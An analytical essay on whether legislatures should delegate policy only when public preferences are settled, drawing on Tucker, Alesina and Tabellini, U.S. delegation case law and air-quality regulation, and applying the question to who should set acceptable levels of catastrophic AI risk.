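# Settled public preferences as a condition for delegating policy to independent agencies, and the case of catastrophic AI risk

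## Independent agencies and the question of who chooses their goals

An independent agency is a public body that decides policy in its field without day-to-day instructions from elected politicians. Central banks are the best-known kind. A legislature creates the agency by law, gives it a goal and some powers, and can take the powers back only by changing the law. This transfer, called delegation, means that voters can remove the politicians who set up the agency but not the people who run it. One response to this problem is that a legislature should delegate a goal only when the public broadly and stably agrees on it. Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave the best-known version of this principle in *Unelected Power*, a lecture on his book of that name.

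Monetary policy goals are fairly easy to write into law. The US Congress has told the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to pursue stable prices, high employment and moderate interest rates, and hardly anyone opposes stable prices. Suppose Congress wanted a similar agency to guard against catastrophic AI risk, meaning the chance that AI contributes to mass death, comparable damage or a lasting loss of human control. An instruction to "prevent catastrophe" would not be enough, because the only sure way to reduce that chance to zero is to have no advanced AI. The law would have to specify an acceptable level of risk, such as one in ten thousand or one in a million a year, and legislators have no obvious source for that number.

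Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count a risk as catastrophic if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. These definitions set how large the harm must be, but not how probable it may be. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly settled an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. For uses such as emergency response and clinical triage, it finds no existing consensus that a regulator could write down, and no accident record from which to derive an acceptable rate. Setting a rate for catastrophes is harder still, because nobody can wait for several to happen and learn from the record.

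### What makes an agency independent

Tucker gives three marks of an independent agency. It controls the policy instruments that the legislature has delegated to it (for a central bank, chiefly the interest rate). Its policymakers have job security, so the head of government cannot sack them for an unwelcome decision. It also has its own budget, or at least does not have to ask the legislature for money every year, so the legislature cannot cut off its funding.

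By that test the United States has few independent agencies. The Federal Reserve qualifies. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts writes that its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, that the president may remove them only "for cause", and that Congress does not control its budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock markets, fails the test, though people usually call it independent, because Congress votes its budget annually and so keeps some influence over it. Tucker classes it as semi-independent.

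An executive agency is less insulated from politics than an independent one. The Environmental Protection Agency writes and enforces binding rules, but the president can influence how it does so from day to day. An advisory body doesn't make policy decisions. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, publishes estimates of what bills would cost, but they don't bind Congress when it votes.

In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that expertise alone justifies only an advisory body, because experts could publish their findings and leave the decisions to elected politicians. He is responding to an argument often made for independent agencies, that their subjects are too technical for politicians. AI is certainly technical, but a panel of AI scientists could publicly tell a minister that a certain system is dangerous. Giving the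 panel, rather than the minister, the power to stop that system requires a justification other than expertise.

In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, from dismissal by the president. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection. Tucker had not counted the commission as independent even before the ruling, because of its annual budget. In *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown writes that the ruling will almost certainly extend to the heads of other agencies, including the federal energy and product-safety regulators.

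The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day. President Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the justices voted five to four to leave her in office while her lawsuit continues. They ruled narrowly, because the president had not given her a proper chance to answer the charges. But the majority also held that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional, because the Federal Reserve continues a tradition of central banks outside presidential control that goes back to 1791.

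An AI safety agency would have no such predecessors. If an American agency wrote and enforced binding rules for AI companies, the president could very probably dismiss its heads at will, although this is uncertain because the justices declined to define the outer limits of executive power. The agency would then fail Tucker's test of job security, however carefully Congress drafted the statute. Other countries have more freedom to make regulators independent. Britain's financial conduct, communications and utility regulators all meet Tucker's definition of independence.

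### Why a government might tie its own hands

If expertise is not the reason for independence, the best candidate explanation is credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the promiser has given up the power to break it easily. The U.S. Supreme Court majority gives an early American example. The Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. To win back trust, it had to "tie its own hands", in Roberts's phrase, by giving the power to create money to a new Bank of North America.

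A small example with invented numbers brings out the logic. It is an illustration and does not describe any real economy. Suppose that the government and the public share one measure of how badly things are going:

loss = ½ × (inflation)² − 4 × (surprise inflation)

Surprise inflation is actual inflation minus the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. The squared term represents the harm from inflation, which grows at an increasing rate as inflation rises. The other term represents the benefit of surprise inflation, which lowers the real value of the agreed wages and so leads firms to hire more workers. In this example, everyone welcomes the extra jobs.

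If the government promises zero inflation and people believe it, the government is tempted to break the promise. Each further point of surprise inflation brings 4 units of benefit, while the harm from a further point roughly equals the inflation rate already reached. The government therefore benefits from raising inflation until it reaches 4%, where the total benefit is 16 and the total harm is 8, for a net gain of 8.

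Workers and firms can do this calculation too, so they expect 4% inflation and write it into their contracts. When 4% arrives, it surprises nobody, so it creates no extra jobs and the loss is 8. The government would make things worse by delivering 0% after everyone has prepared for 4%. The surprise would be minus 4, firms would find labour too expensive and cut jobs, and the loss would be 16.

| Loss in the illustration | Government delivers 0% | Government delivers 4% |
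|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 0 | −8 (a gain) |
| People expect 4% | 16 | 8 |

A government free to choose ends up in the bottom right-hand corner. It does better if it gives up that choice by handing control of the interest rate to officials it cannot sack, because expected and actual inflation are then both 0% and there is no loss.

This works only if the officials do not share the politicians' temptation. Tucker, drawing on the economists Alesina and Tabellini, argues that politicians want popularity now, while technocrats want a professional and public reputation for doing the job they were given. Building that reputation requires a mandate clear enough for outsiders to see whether the officials have kept to it.

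The economist Larry Summers objected to Tucker in 2017 that the argument loses its force when inflation is too low rather than too high. Tucker replied that the problem of trust is wider than the textbook case. After the 2008 crisis, he argues, politicians in charge of monetary policy would have found it hard to give the economy the stimulus it needed, because voters with savings disliked low interest rates. If they had tried, people would have suspected them of planning to inflate away the government's debts. This is a good reply, and the high inflation of the early 2020s has since weakened Summers's point somewhat.

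In this example, people need not agree on what the extra jobs are worth. If the 4 were a 2 or a 10, everyone would still prefer a lasting policy of 0%, because no lasting policy can keep surprising people, and without surprises there are no extra jobs. (Real central banks do face choices between inflation and jobs in the short run, so the agreement is less perfect in practice.) Limits on AI are different. If a safety rule delays a useful medicine, the delay does just as much harm when everyone expects it. People who value the benefits of AI differently will therefore want different levels of risk, even when every promise is fully credible.

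AI policy also has a commitment problem. A government that has promised to stop dangerous systems will be tempted to allow one when a rival country is ahead. An independent agency could help it keep that promise, but someone must first decide what the promise should be.

### Agreement on the end, the level and the price

Three people who share a flat all want it warm in winter, so they agree on the end. They don't agree on the level, because one is comfortable at 18 degrees and another wants 22. The price is a third question, and it covers both what people give up and who gives it up. Here it is the heating bill, and whether the person who is out all day should pay a full third of it.

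Suppose some flatmates are tired of arguing about the heating and put one of them in charge of the thermostat. If they tell her to set it to 20 degrees and split the bill equally, they have given her a task. If they just tell her to keep the flat warm, she will choose the temperature and spend the others' money, and she may honestly believe that she is only doing what everybody agreed.

Legislatures often give agencies vague instructions of the "keep it warm" kind, and Tucker lists several. Congress has asked the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health from air pollution with an "adequate margin of safety", and the agency has to work out what is adequate. Congress has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly and help firms raise capital, without specifying how to weigh these goals when they conflict. Tucker noted in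 2018 that the commission's new chair planned to shift the emphasis towards raising capital, which required no change in the law. Congress gave even the Federal Reserve only the words "stable prices", and the Fed decided for itself in 2012 that they meant 2% inflation.

People who agree that safety is the goal may still disagree widely about how much risk to accept. Nobody wants an industrial accident that kills a thousand people. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the yearly probability that regulators accept for such an accident ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, a 100,000-fold difference, depending on the industry and the country.

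Koessler and colleagues also explain that setting any such number requires somebody to decide how to weigh the possible harms against the benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how cautious to be when these estimates are uncertain. Most of these judgements involve trade-offs. Whether a stricter level is worth having depends on what people give up for it, so whoever picks the level has usually also decided how much people should give up, even if nobody wrote that down. The same paper observes that AI companies now make these choices implicitly each time they develop or release a system.

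### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. For example, under an American aviation rule quoted by Koessler and colleagues, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability beyond which the developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, sets one at the point where a model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems.

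AI companies work mostly with capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. These thresholds are easier to apply because testers can check whether a model succeeds at a task, whereas estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to set a risk threshold, use it to choose their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds in daily decisions.

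Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold requires a risk model, an account of how an ability could lead to harm. For an AI model that can explain how to make a biological weapon, the relevant factors include how many people would want to misuse it, whether they could get access, what else they would need, and how well society could defend itself. The same ability can carry very different risks depending on these factors. An AI model would get the same result on a capability test whether a company offered it to a few vetted laboratories or published it for anyone to download and alter, even though the risk could differ greatly. A capability threshold set without a risk threshold therefore leaves the accepted level of risk unstated.

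## The case for delegating only settled goals

A legislature that tells an agency to keep people safe, without saying how safe, leaves the agency to choose the level of safety. Tucker worries less about this when the president or Congress can still put pressure on the agency, because that pressure gives its choices some democratic legitimacy. He sets stricter conditions for independent agencies. He thinks the legislature should delegate a policy to one only after a wide public debate, and only if all seven of the Delegation Criteria in his book hold. *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a post on the economics website Money and Banking, reprints the criteria.

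| No. | Criterion, in short | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The legislature can specify the goal | Settled preferences |
| 2 | Society's preferences are fairly stable, and the problem is a major social cost | Settled preferences |
| 3 | Governments have trouble committing credibly to a settled policy | Credible commitment |
| 4 | The policy tools are likely to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them | Competence |
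| 5 | The agency will not face big choices about who gains and who loses, about society's values, or about who holds political power | Limits on what officials decide |
| 6 | The legislature is able to oversee the agency, and to check whether the whole arrangement works | Oversight |
| 7 | Society can reward the officials with prestige for sticking to the goal | Motivation |

The first two criteria make up the settled-preferences condition, which Jens van 't Klooster's review of Tucker summarizes as a stable consensus in society on a well-defined goal. Taken literally, the second criterion requires only stability, and a society can be stably divided, as the United States is over guns. But in The Regulatory Review, Tucker also calls for "cross-party and public consensus" before a legislature insulates an agency. The American Interest's review of his book likewise interprets him as meaning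 support across parties and over time.

The fifth criterion deals with goals that people share while disagreeing about who should pay for them. Tucker gives tax and social security as examples. Almost everyone wants pensioners to have enough to live on, but an agency that set pensions would also have to decide how much to take from people of working age. The criterion still allows an agency's decisions to affect who gains and who loses. Van 't Klooster reads it as permitting this as long as the mandate specifies how officials should make such choices.

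Van 't Klooster thinks it implausible that failing any single condition would make an agency illegitimate. With the book's further rules on agency design, he counts from 17 to more than 40 conditions, one of which is a ban on ruinous fines. The American Interest treats the criteria as a guide to good practice, since legislatures will go on delegating regardless of what Tucker writes. Both points are fair about the ban on ruinous fines, but the settled-preferences condition is harder to drop because most of the argument for independence depends on it.

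### Why the goal has to come first

Voters can replace an elected government that fails, so they can be furious with it and still believe in the system of government. They cannot replace the governors of a central bank, and Tucker fears that if those officials fail badly, people will slowly lose trust in the system itself.

Voters still have some recourse, because they can elect a legislature that rewrites the agency's law. How much that helps depends on the country. Tucker observes that the British Parliament can legislate easily, while American laws are hard to pass and then hard to change. The "Audit the Fed" campaign after the 2008 crisis lends his fear some support. According to The American Interest, Representative Ron Paul signed up 320 co-sponsors in 2009 for a bill to audit the Federal Reserve. Paul, who also wrote a book called *End the Fed*, kept pushing an audit bill long after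 Congress had ordered an audit and the results had come out.

The case is also a problem for Tucker, because the Fed's goal of stable prices is about as widely shared as any American agency's, and that agreement did not protect it from public anger. But much of the anger was about emergency loans to firms that the Fed refused to name. The Fed's task as an emergency lender was much less well defined than its task of keeping prices stable, and Money and Banking argues that its obligations and limits in that role still need clarifying.

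In his seventh criterion, Tucker writes of binding officials "to the mast", an image of commitment from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked because he had already decided to sail home. If he and his crew had disagreed about where to go, tying him up would only have decided who got his way.

Governments break promises for good reasons as well as bad ones, which complicates this step. Van 't Klooster notes that Tucker counts a government as lacking credibility even if it is just likely to change its view of the public interest. A central banker is doing her job when she ignores a minister's request for a pre-election boom, but she obstructs democracy if she refuses something that voters have come to want. The two requests look much the same from inside the agency. The history of public opinion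 helps to tell them apart. If most people have wanted roughly the same thing for decades, a minister who suddenly wants the opposite is probably giving in to temptation.

Democracies protect judges from dismissal even though people disagree bitterly about how cases should end. Tucker accepts that the need for fair judgement in individual cases can justify insulation from politicians, but he denies that it can justify a power to issue rules. For example, a judge who decides whether a company broke a safety rule needs protection from a minister who likes the company, but that is no reason to let the judge write the rule.

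The need for commitment cannot be the whole case for independence either, because most of government has trouble keeping promises. The economist Alan Blinder argued in 1997 that an independent agency could run some parts of tax policy. In The Regulatory Review, Tucker cites that essay as a sign of how far delegation could go if the need for commitment were enough to justify it. He thinks it is not enough, because citizens don't want unelected officials to make big choices about distribution or basic values. This is a claim about what the public will accept, so surveys could in principle prove it wrong.

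Tucker requires both that people agree on a goal and that the legislature write it down clearly. A goal can meet only one of these conditions, since keeping children safe is popular but unclear, and banning petrol cars by next year is clear but unpopular. Without a clear goal, officials cannot earn a reputation for meeting it. A specific goal also limits what politicians can achieve through appointments. If the legal goal is only to "protect consumers", a president can change the policy by replacing the person in charge.

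In the last step of his argument, he rejects expertise as a reason to give officials power rather than an advisory role. But a minister may not be able to tell good advice from bad, or may have no reason to care about the difference. Economists have formalized a version of this objection.

### What politicians and officials work for

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), ask whether society should give a task to an elected politician or to an independent official. In their model, the result of a policy is the sum of the policymaker's ability, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the result. The politician wants re-election, and wins it if voters do at least as well as they would expect to under an average replacement. The official wants a reputation for ability among professional peers and future employers.

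Let A be the variance of ability, meaning how widely the ability of possible policymakers varies, and let N be the variance of luck. If both jobs carry the same reward and the cost of effort is half its square (an assumption that keeps the algebra short), the model gives:

official's effort = A ÷ (A + N)

politician's effort = 1 ÷ √(2π × (A + N))

Some invented numbers illustrate what happens as a task gets harder. With N and A both at 1, the official's effort is 0.50 and the politician's is 0.28. If A rises to 4 because few people are good at the task, the official's effort rises to 0.80 and the politician's falls to 0.18. The important result is that their efforts move in opposite directions. The size of the gap between them means little, because it depends on how much each of them values the job.

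When results depend heavily on individual talent, an official works harder because good results are better evidence of talent. A politician only needs results good enough to win reelection, and in that case extra effort is less likely to decide the election. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that difficult technical tasks are better left to officials. They add that peers can judge technical work more easily than voters can.

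This is a better argument for expertise than the one Tucker rejects, because it is based on incentives, and a minister with excellent advisers still has a politician's incentives. But it does not support letting an agency choose its own goal. The model requires someone to define the measure of performance in advance, much as British politicians choose the inflation target while the Bank of England chooses the interest rate.

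Alesina and Tabellini then change the task to dividing a cake among three voters. The politician needs only two votes, so he gives half the cake to each of two voters and nothing to the third. An official instructed to be fair gives each voter a third. Voters who don't yet know whether they will be in the majority prefer the fair official, provided they can write the instruction down and trust the official to follow it. If the official divides the cake arbitrarily, cautious voters prefer the politician, who always gives a share to two of the three.

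On this account, Tucker's rule against delegating distribution is too strict. The model suggests another reason why agencies rarely control distribution: politicians want to keep a power that helps them build majorities. Alesina and Tabellini also cite a study by Stuti Khemani of India, where an independent Finance Commission shares out revenue among the states by preset criteria such as poverty. Khemani found that this commission's transfers matched the stated aims of fairness better than those of a second commission made up of politicians and members of the government.

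But this result depends on the model's assumption that everyone would accept equal shares as fair before knowing their own place. Real voters already know whether they are rich or poor, and they disagree about what fairness means. India's commission had its criteria before it started work, so it applied an existing answer to the distributional question. Tucker could accept that, at least on van 't Klooster's reading of the fifth criterion.

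The sequel, Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (2008), extends the model to several tasks and comes closer to the settled-preferences condition. Politicians are better if society's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or if compensating the losers from a policy is important. Officials are better if politicians tend to think short-term and break promises, or if vested interests have a lot at stake. Voters judge a politician by their own well-being, so he has a reason to adjust policy when their preferences change. An official's reputation depends on achieving the goal in the mandate, even if voters no longer want it.

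### How likely a change of mind has to be

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Policy is a point on a scale, and the public's loss is the square of the distance between the policy it gets and the policy it wants.

A politician in charge follows the public when its wishes change, but always ends up 2 points away from them because of lobbying or the next election. The loss is the square of that distance, so it is always 2² = 4. An agency with a fixed mandate delivers exactly what the public wanted when the legislature wrote the law, for a loss of 0. If the public's wishes then move by 5 points, the agency stays where it was, and the loss rises to 5² = 25.

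If the probability of such a shift is p, the agency's expected loss is 25p. Delegation is better when 25p is less than 4, that is, when p is below 16%.

| Chance that preferences shift | Expected cost with the politician | Expected cost with the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 1.25 |
| 16% | 4 | 4 |
| 40% | 4 | 10 |

The 16% limit depends on the other numbers. If the politician's bias is 4 points instead of 2, delegation is better up to a 64% chance of a shift, so a large enough bias can justify delegating a goal that people will probably abandon. With the original bias, if the legislature catches a shift halfway through the period and updates the mandate, the loss from the shift falls to 12.5 and the limit rises from 16% to 32%. But van 't Klooster points out that frequent updates would defeat the purpose of making the agency independent.

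This calculation weighs settled preferences against political bias. Tucker makes them a requirement, and there are reasons to side with him. In practice, the legislators who want to delegate will be the ones estimating the chance that preferences shift. Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review that Congress has powerful incentives to delegate without setting clear goals, so its members may be too ready to call a question settled. The calculation also leaves out any loss of trust in government among people who find they cannot vote a policy out. Even so, a requirement of "reasonably stable" preferences needs some cut-off, and the right cut-off is higher where politicians are less trustworthy.

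### Clean air and resilient banks

Tucker illustrates the condition by contrasting financial stability with environmental policy. In The Regulatory Review he writes that nobody seriously calls for more financial crises, whereas the constituency for environmental policy is "fractured". An independent agency could therefore look after financial stability but should not run environmental policy.

The comparison as it stands is uneven, because hardly anyone calls for dirtier air either. People disagree about how clean the air should be and who should pay for it, and they have similar disagreements about banks. Rules that force banks to rely less on borrowed money make failures less likely, but bankers complain that they also make loans more expensive. In both fields, people agree on the goal but not obviously on how far to pursue it or what price to accept.

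Tucker deals with this problem in his proposal for banking. His starting point is that banks are fragile by design. They promise depositors their money on demand but lend most of it out for years at a time, so a rumour can bring down a sound bank. Tucker argues that the agency's goal should be resilience, meaning that the financial system can keep providing its core services through a period of stress. He does not want an agency to manage the ups and downs of credit, because nobody has suggested a goal for that task that outsiders could monitor.

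Elected politicians must then decide, or at least approve, how resilient the system should be, taking into account any long-run costs to the economy. Money and Banking reports Tucker's suggestion that they could express this as a limit on how often to expect a crisis like that of 2008. If they chose, hypothetically, once in a hundred years, the agency would work out how much capital banks need to meet that standard. It would interpret its existing duty to keep each bank "safe and sound" by the same standard, and tighten or relax its rules as conditions changed to keep the system that resilient.

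Tucker also limits what the agency may do to pursue this goal. Household debt can build up and drag on the economy without threatening the banks, and he leaves that problem to the elected government, perhaps with public advice from the central bank. He objects to blanket caps on how much people may borrow against their homes or incomes, because the agency has less intrusive ways to protect the banks.

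Under this division of labour, politicians decide the question of value and the agency decides the technical question. Checking whether the agency has met its standard is harder than monitoring inflation, which statisticians publish every month. If the standard is one crisis in a hundred years, ten years without a crisis provide almost no evidence of whether the agency has met it. The legislature would have to check intermediate measures, such as how banks perform in simulated crises. Money and Banking acknowledges that the information is often confidential, and that nobody can yet predict reliably how much the newer tools achieve. This uncertainty is a serious gap under Tucker's fourth criterion, which requires tools that are likely to work.

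If elected politicians can set a resilience standard for banks, they can presumably set a standard for air pollution too, and an independent agency could enforce it. The remaining difference would be that both main parties might accept the resilience standard for decades, whereas each new majority might want to rewrite the pollution standard. An independent agency would then keep in place the pollution standard of whichever party won first.

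Survey data could test whether opinion about banking is really so calm, but Money and Banking offers none when it calls financial resilience an enduring American preference. The post ends by complaining that the government of the day seemed more likely to weaken resilience than strengthen it. That may be the kind of temptation an independent agency ought to resist, but it may also be a sign that people agree about avoiding crises and disagree about how much to pay to avoid them.

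### Agencies that fail the test

Several existing arrangements fail Tucker's test, and competition law (antitrust) is the clearest case. Its statutes are so vague that people other than legislators have had to decide what they are for. A few decades ago American judges moved from the Harvard School, which distrusted markets dominated by a few large firms, to the Chicago School, which asks mainly whether a firm's conduct raises prices or reduces output. That changed which mergers and practices were legal across the economy. Tucker objects that no elected representative chose the new policy. He takes no side between the two schools, and his objection would apply equally to a move in the other direction.

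He calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime. The International Monetary Fund and the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, both insist that supervisors should be independent. But supervisors usually have vague or multiple goals, and they have maintained that they cannot publish the condition of individual banks. Legislators therefore cannot tell whether supervisors are doing their job until a bank fails. Legislators could fix part of this by setting a standard of resilience in law. Secrecy is harder to fix, because publishing that a bank is weak may start a run on it.

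The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, faces another version of the problem. The American Interest describes its task as extending home ownership, limiting risk and protecting financial stability, all at once. Easier mortgages help first-time buyers but increase the risk of defaults, and Congress has not ranked the goals. The American Interest criticized Congress for handing the conflict, unresolved, to an agency whose single head was then protected from dismissal and which did not depend on Congress for its annual budget.

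Tucker thinks Congress also gave too much power to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates financial products for households. Money and Banking describes how, after the 2016 election, the president's budget director became the bureau's acting head and its policy changed sharply. This fits Tucker's warning about appointments, because the bureau's goals were loose enough that a new head could change its direction without a change in the law.

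The test can also count against political control. Tucker thinks public welfare suffers when politicians keep a task that could meet the criteria. He argues that securities regulators now help keep the financial system stable, and that they need as much independence as central banks for this work. Politicians who welcome a stock-market boom may not want anyone to restrain it. The Securities and Exchange Commission also has to balance conflicting goals, and he thinks Congress is right to keep some influence over that work. Money and Banking raises the possibility of splitting the two jobs, as Britain did in 2012.

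### What American courts require

American constitutional law also limits delegation, through the nondelegation doctrine. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the courts have held that Congress may not pass that power on. But Congress may let agencies fill in the details of a law as long as it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test that dates from 1928.

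A recent application is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A 1996 law requires telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate or maximum, but told the Federal Communications Commission to collect what was "sufficient" for the programmes. The commission calculates the rate each quarter by dividing the expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. In early 2022 the rate was 25.2%. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that the payments were a tax and that Congress could not delegate the power to set a tax without a numerical limit.

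The justices rejected the argument by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion holds that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and that words can do this as well as numbers. The word "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed the instruction if he orders 500 pizzas. A numerical limit may be too high to restrain anyone. Congress could satisfy Consumers' Research by letting the commission raise any amount up to $5 trillion, vastly more than the programmes cost.

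Kagan's reasoning is a caution for anyone who wants legislatures to write levels into law, because a numerical limit can be so loose that the agency still makes the real choice. But "sufficient," her example of a good verbal limit, works because the rest of the statute specifies what the money is for. The word would mean very little in an instruction to provide sufficient safety.

The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. One statute let the president ban the transport of certain petroleum products without saying when or why he should. The other let him approve codes of conduct for almost any industry, with little guidance beyond the aim of reviving the economy. The Court has upheld statutes telling agencies to regulate in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates, and to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the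 public health". Tucker complains about phrases like these. A Harvard Law Review comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". It adds that the ruling disappointed commentators, who had expected a revival after four justices signalled support for one in 2019.

Tucker wants the courts to revive the doctrine for independent agencies only, so that officials whom nobody can dismiss don't make long-term trade-offs or define their own mission. In a separate opinion in the 2025 case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh also singled out delegation to independent agencies as troubling, because the president, whom the whole country elects, does not control them. Tucker wants Congress to set clearer goals, while Kavanaugh's concern suggests giving the president more power. The *Trump v. Slaughter* ruling a year later moved American law a long way towards presidential control.

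Tucker concedes that judges would need a political norm behind them before they could enforce a stricter rule, because their own legitimacy would be at stake. Even then, they could enforce only part of his principle. A court can decide from a statute whether its goal is clear, but it has no good way to find out whether the public agrees with that goal or will still agree in twenty years.

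## The case for delegating contested questions too

If legislatures could delegate only the questions people agree on, they would have to settle every disputed question themselves. Several scholars think this asks too much of legislatures. They accept that people disagree about how clean or safe the world should be, but would still let administrators decide many of these questions.

### Expertise as a reason to delegate

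James Landis helped write the American securities laws of the 1930s, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and then became dean of Harvard Law School. In *Reconstructing the Administrative State in an Era of Economic and Democratic Crisis*, Rahman calls the lectures Landis gave at Yale in 1938 a powerful defence of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's economic reform programme, which had created several new agencies.

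Landis started from the limits of legislatures and courts. Legislators have to deal with every subject at once, while judges see only the disputes litigants bring them and learn mostly what the two sides choose to tell them. Railways, electricity and stock markets needed people who would study one industry all year, investigate problems without waiting for a lawsuit, and change the rules as the industry changed. Landis concluded that legislatures should give agencies broad powers and let them work out much of the policy.

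A partial answer to Tucker's view that experts should only advise is that an agency supervising thousands of firms makes far more decisions than a legislature could vote on, however good the advice. But this is a reason to delegate details, and it doesn't make experts authorities on values. A lung specialist can estimate how many people a pollutant will kill, but she has no special knowledge of how many deaths would justify closing a factory.

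Sagy (2017), in *A Better Defense of Big Waiver*, calls expertise the focal point of Landis's book and writes that later scholarship widely discredited it. Landis himself lost some confidence in the agencies. His support for independent agencies in the late 1930s surprised his former colleagues in the Roosevelt administration, according to Cuéllar in *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government*. But in a 1960 report for President-elect John F. Kennedy, he criticized the agencies for long delays and poor appointments and recommended more coordination from the White House.

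### Why administrators should make political decisions

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw makes a more openly political case in *Prodelegation* (Mashaw, 1985), accepting that administrators make value choices and arguing that they should. He was answering critics who thought that vague laws let legislators dodge responsibility. These critics complain that Congress can vote for healthy air, take the credit, and leave an agency to take the blame for the cost. Schoenbrod (2003) later defended their position in *Politics and the Principle That Elected Legislators Should Make the Laws*.

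Mashaw argues that more precise statutes would do little to help voters judge their representatives, because hardly anyone reads statutes and most people go by a candidate's party and general outlook. A voter who does follow legislation can see that her representative voted for a vague law and can hold that against him.

He also doubts that precise laws protect against special interests better than vague ones. A legislator can favour a company most reliably with a precise clause, as tax codes show, because a vague law leaves the company unsure what it will get.

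The more details legislators have to agree on, the less likely they are to pass anything. If they do pass a precise law, it will fit badly when circumstances change, and somebody will then have to make a political judgement that the legislators did not foresee.

Mashaw concludes that broad mandates make policy more responsive to elections, because presidents run the agencies. Suppose Congress had fixed every pollution limit by statute in 1970. A voter who wanted cleaner air in 2020 would have needed a new majority in both houses to change those limits. Under a broad delegation, she could vote for a president who would appoint a different administrator.

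Mashaw's first step is in some tension with his last. Voters who don't follow statutes don't follow agency rules either, and a presidential election covers dozens of issues. Mashaw can reply that voters need to know only a candidate's general outlook, and most know which candidate would be stricter on polluters. That is plausible for air pollution, on which the parties have had recognizable positions for decades, but less plausible for a subject on which they have no such positions.

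The argument from presidential elections also supports delegation only to agencies that the president controls, meaning those whose heads he can dismiss. Tucker's strict conditions apply only to independent agencies, so he and Mashaw disagree less than it first appears. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Mashaw's argument covers more American agencies.

### Agreeing for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein questions whether people need to agree on values at all. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he describes how people often agree on a result, and on a modest explanation for it, while disagreeing about the underlying principle. For example, one person might support a ban on dog fighting because she thinks animals have rights, while her neighbour cares little about dogs but thinks the fights attract criminals. Both can vote for the ban without settling what humans owe to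 animals.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also describes the opposite case, in which people agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" but disagree about what it requires. Constitutions depend on such phrases because people who disagree about particulars can still accept them.

"Protect public health" is an abstract phrase of this kind, and nearly everyone can support it for their own reasons. In principle, people could also agree on a specific pollution limit for different reasons. But a ban offers only two options, for or against, whereas a limit can be set at any level, and people with different reasons tend to favor different levels.

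Suppose three people are discussing a limit for some pollutant. A man with asthma will accept any limit up to 10, a doctor will accept anything from 8 to 12, and a factory owner will accept 9 or more. Any limit from 9 to 10 suits all three, whatever their reasons. In general, agreement is possible when the highest minimum is no higher than the lowest maximum. If the owner's minimum rises to 11, above the asthmatic man's maximum of 10, no limit will suit everyone.

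Sunstein's idea therefore applies to numbers when people's acceptable ranges overlap. When the ranges don't overlap, people may still accept a number because they accept how it was chosen. They then agree about who should decide, and they can also reach that agreement for different reasons. American air-quality law relies heavily on this kind of agreement.

### Who decides how clean the air should be

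The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common air pollutants. Each main limit must be "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". Congress wrote those phrases in 1970 and left the numbers to the agency. A committee of outside scientists advises the agency, but the final decision belongs to the EPA's administrator, whom the president appoints and can dismiss.

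In 1997 the EPA issued new limits for ozone and particles. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the EPA had found no principle in the law for setting the limits. Some pollutants have no known safe level, so any limit above zero allows some harm. The court wanted the agency to explain how much harm it would allow and why.

Judge David Tatel dissented in *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. He pointed out that the EPA had used guidelines from the American Thoracic Society, a medical association, to decide which health effects were significant enough to prevent. This made the agency's choices less arbitrary, but it also meant that the agency relied on another unelected body's judgement of what counts as serious harm.

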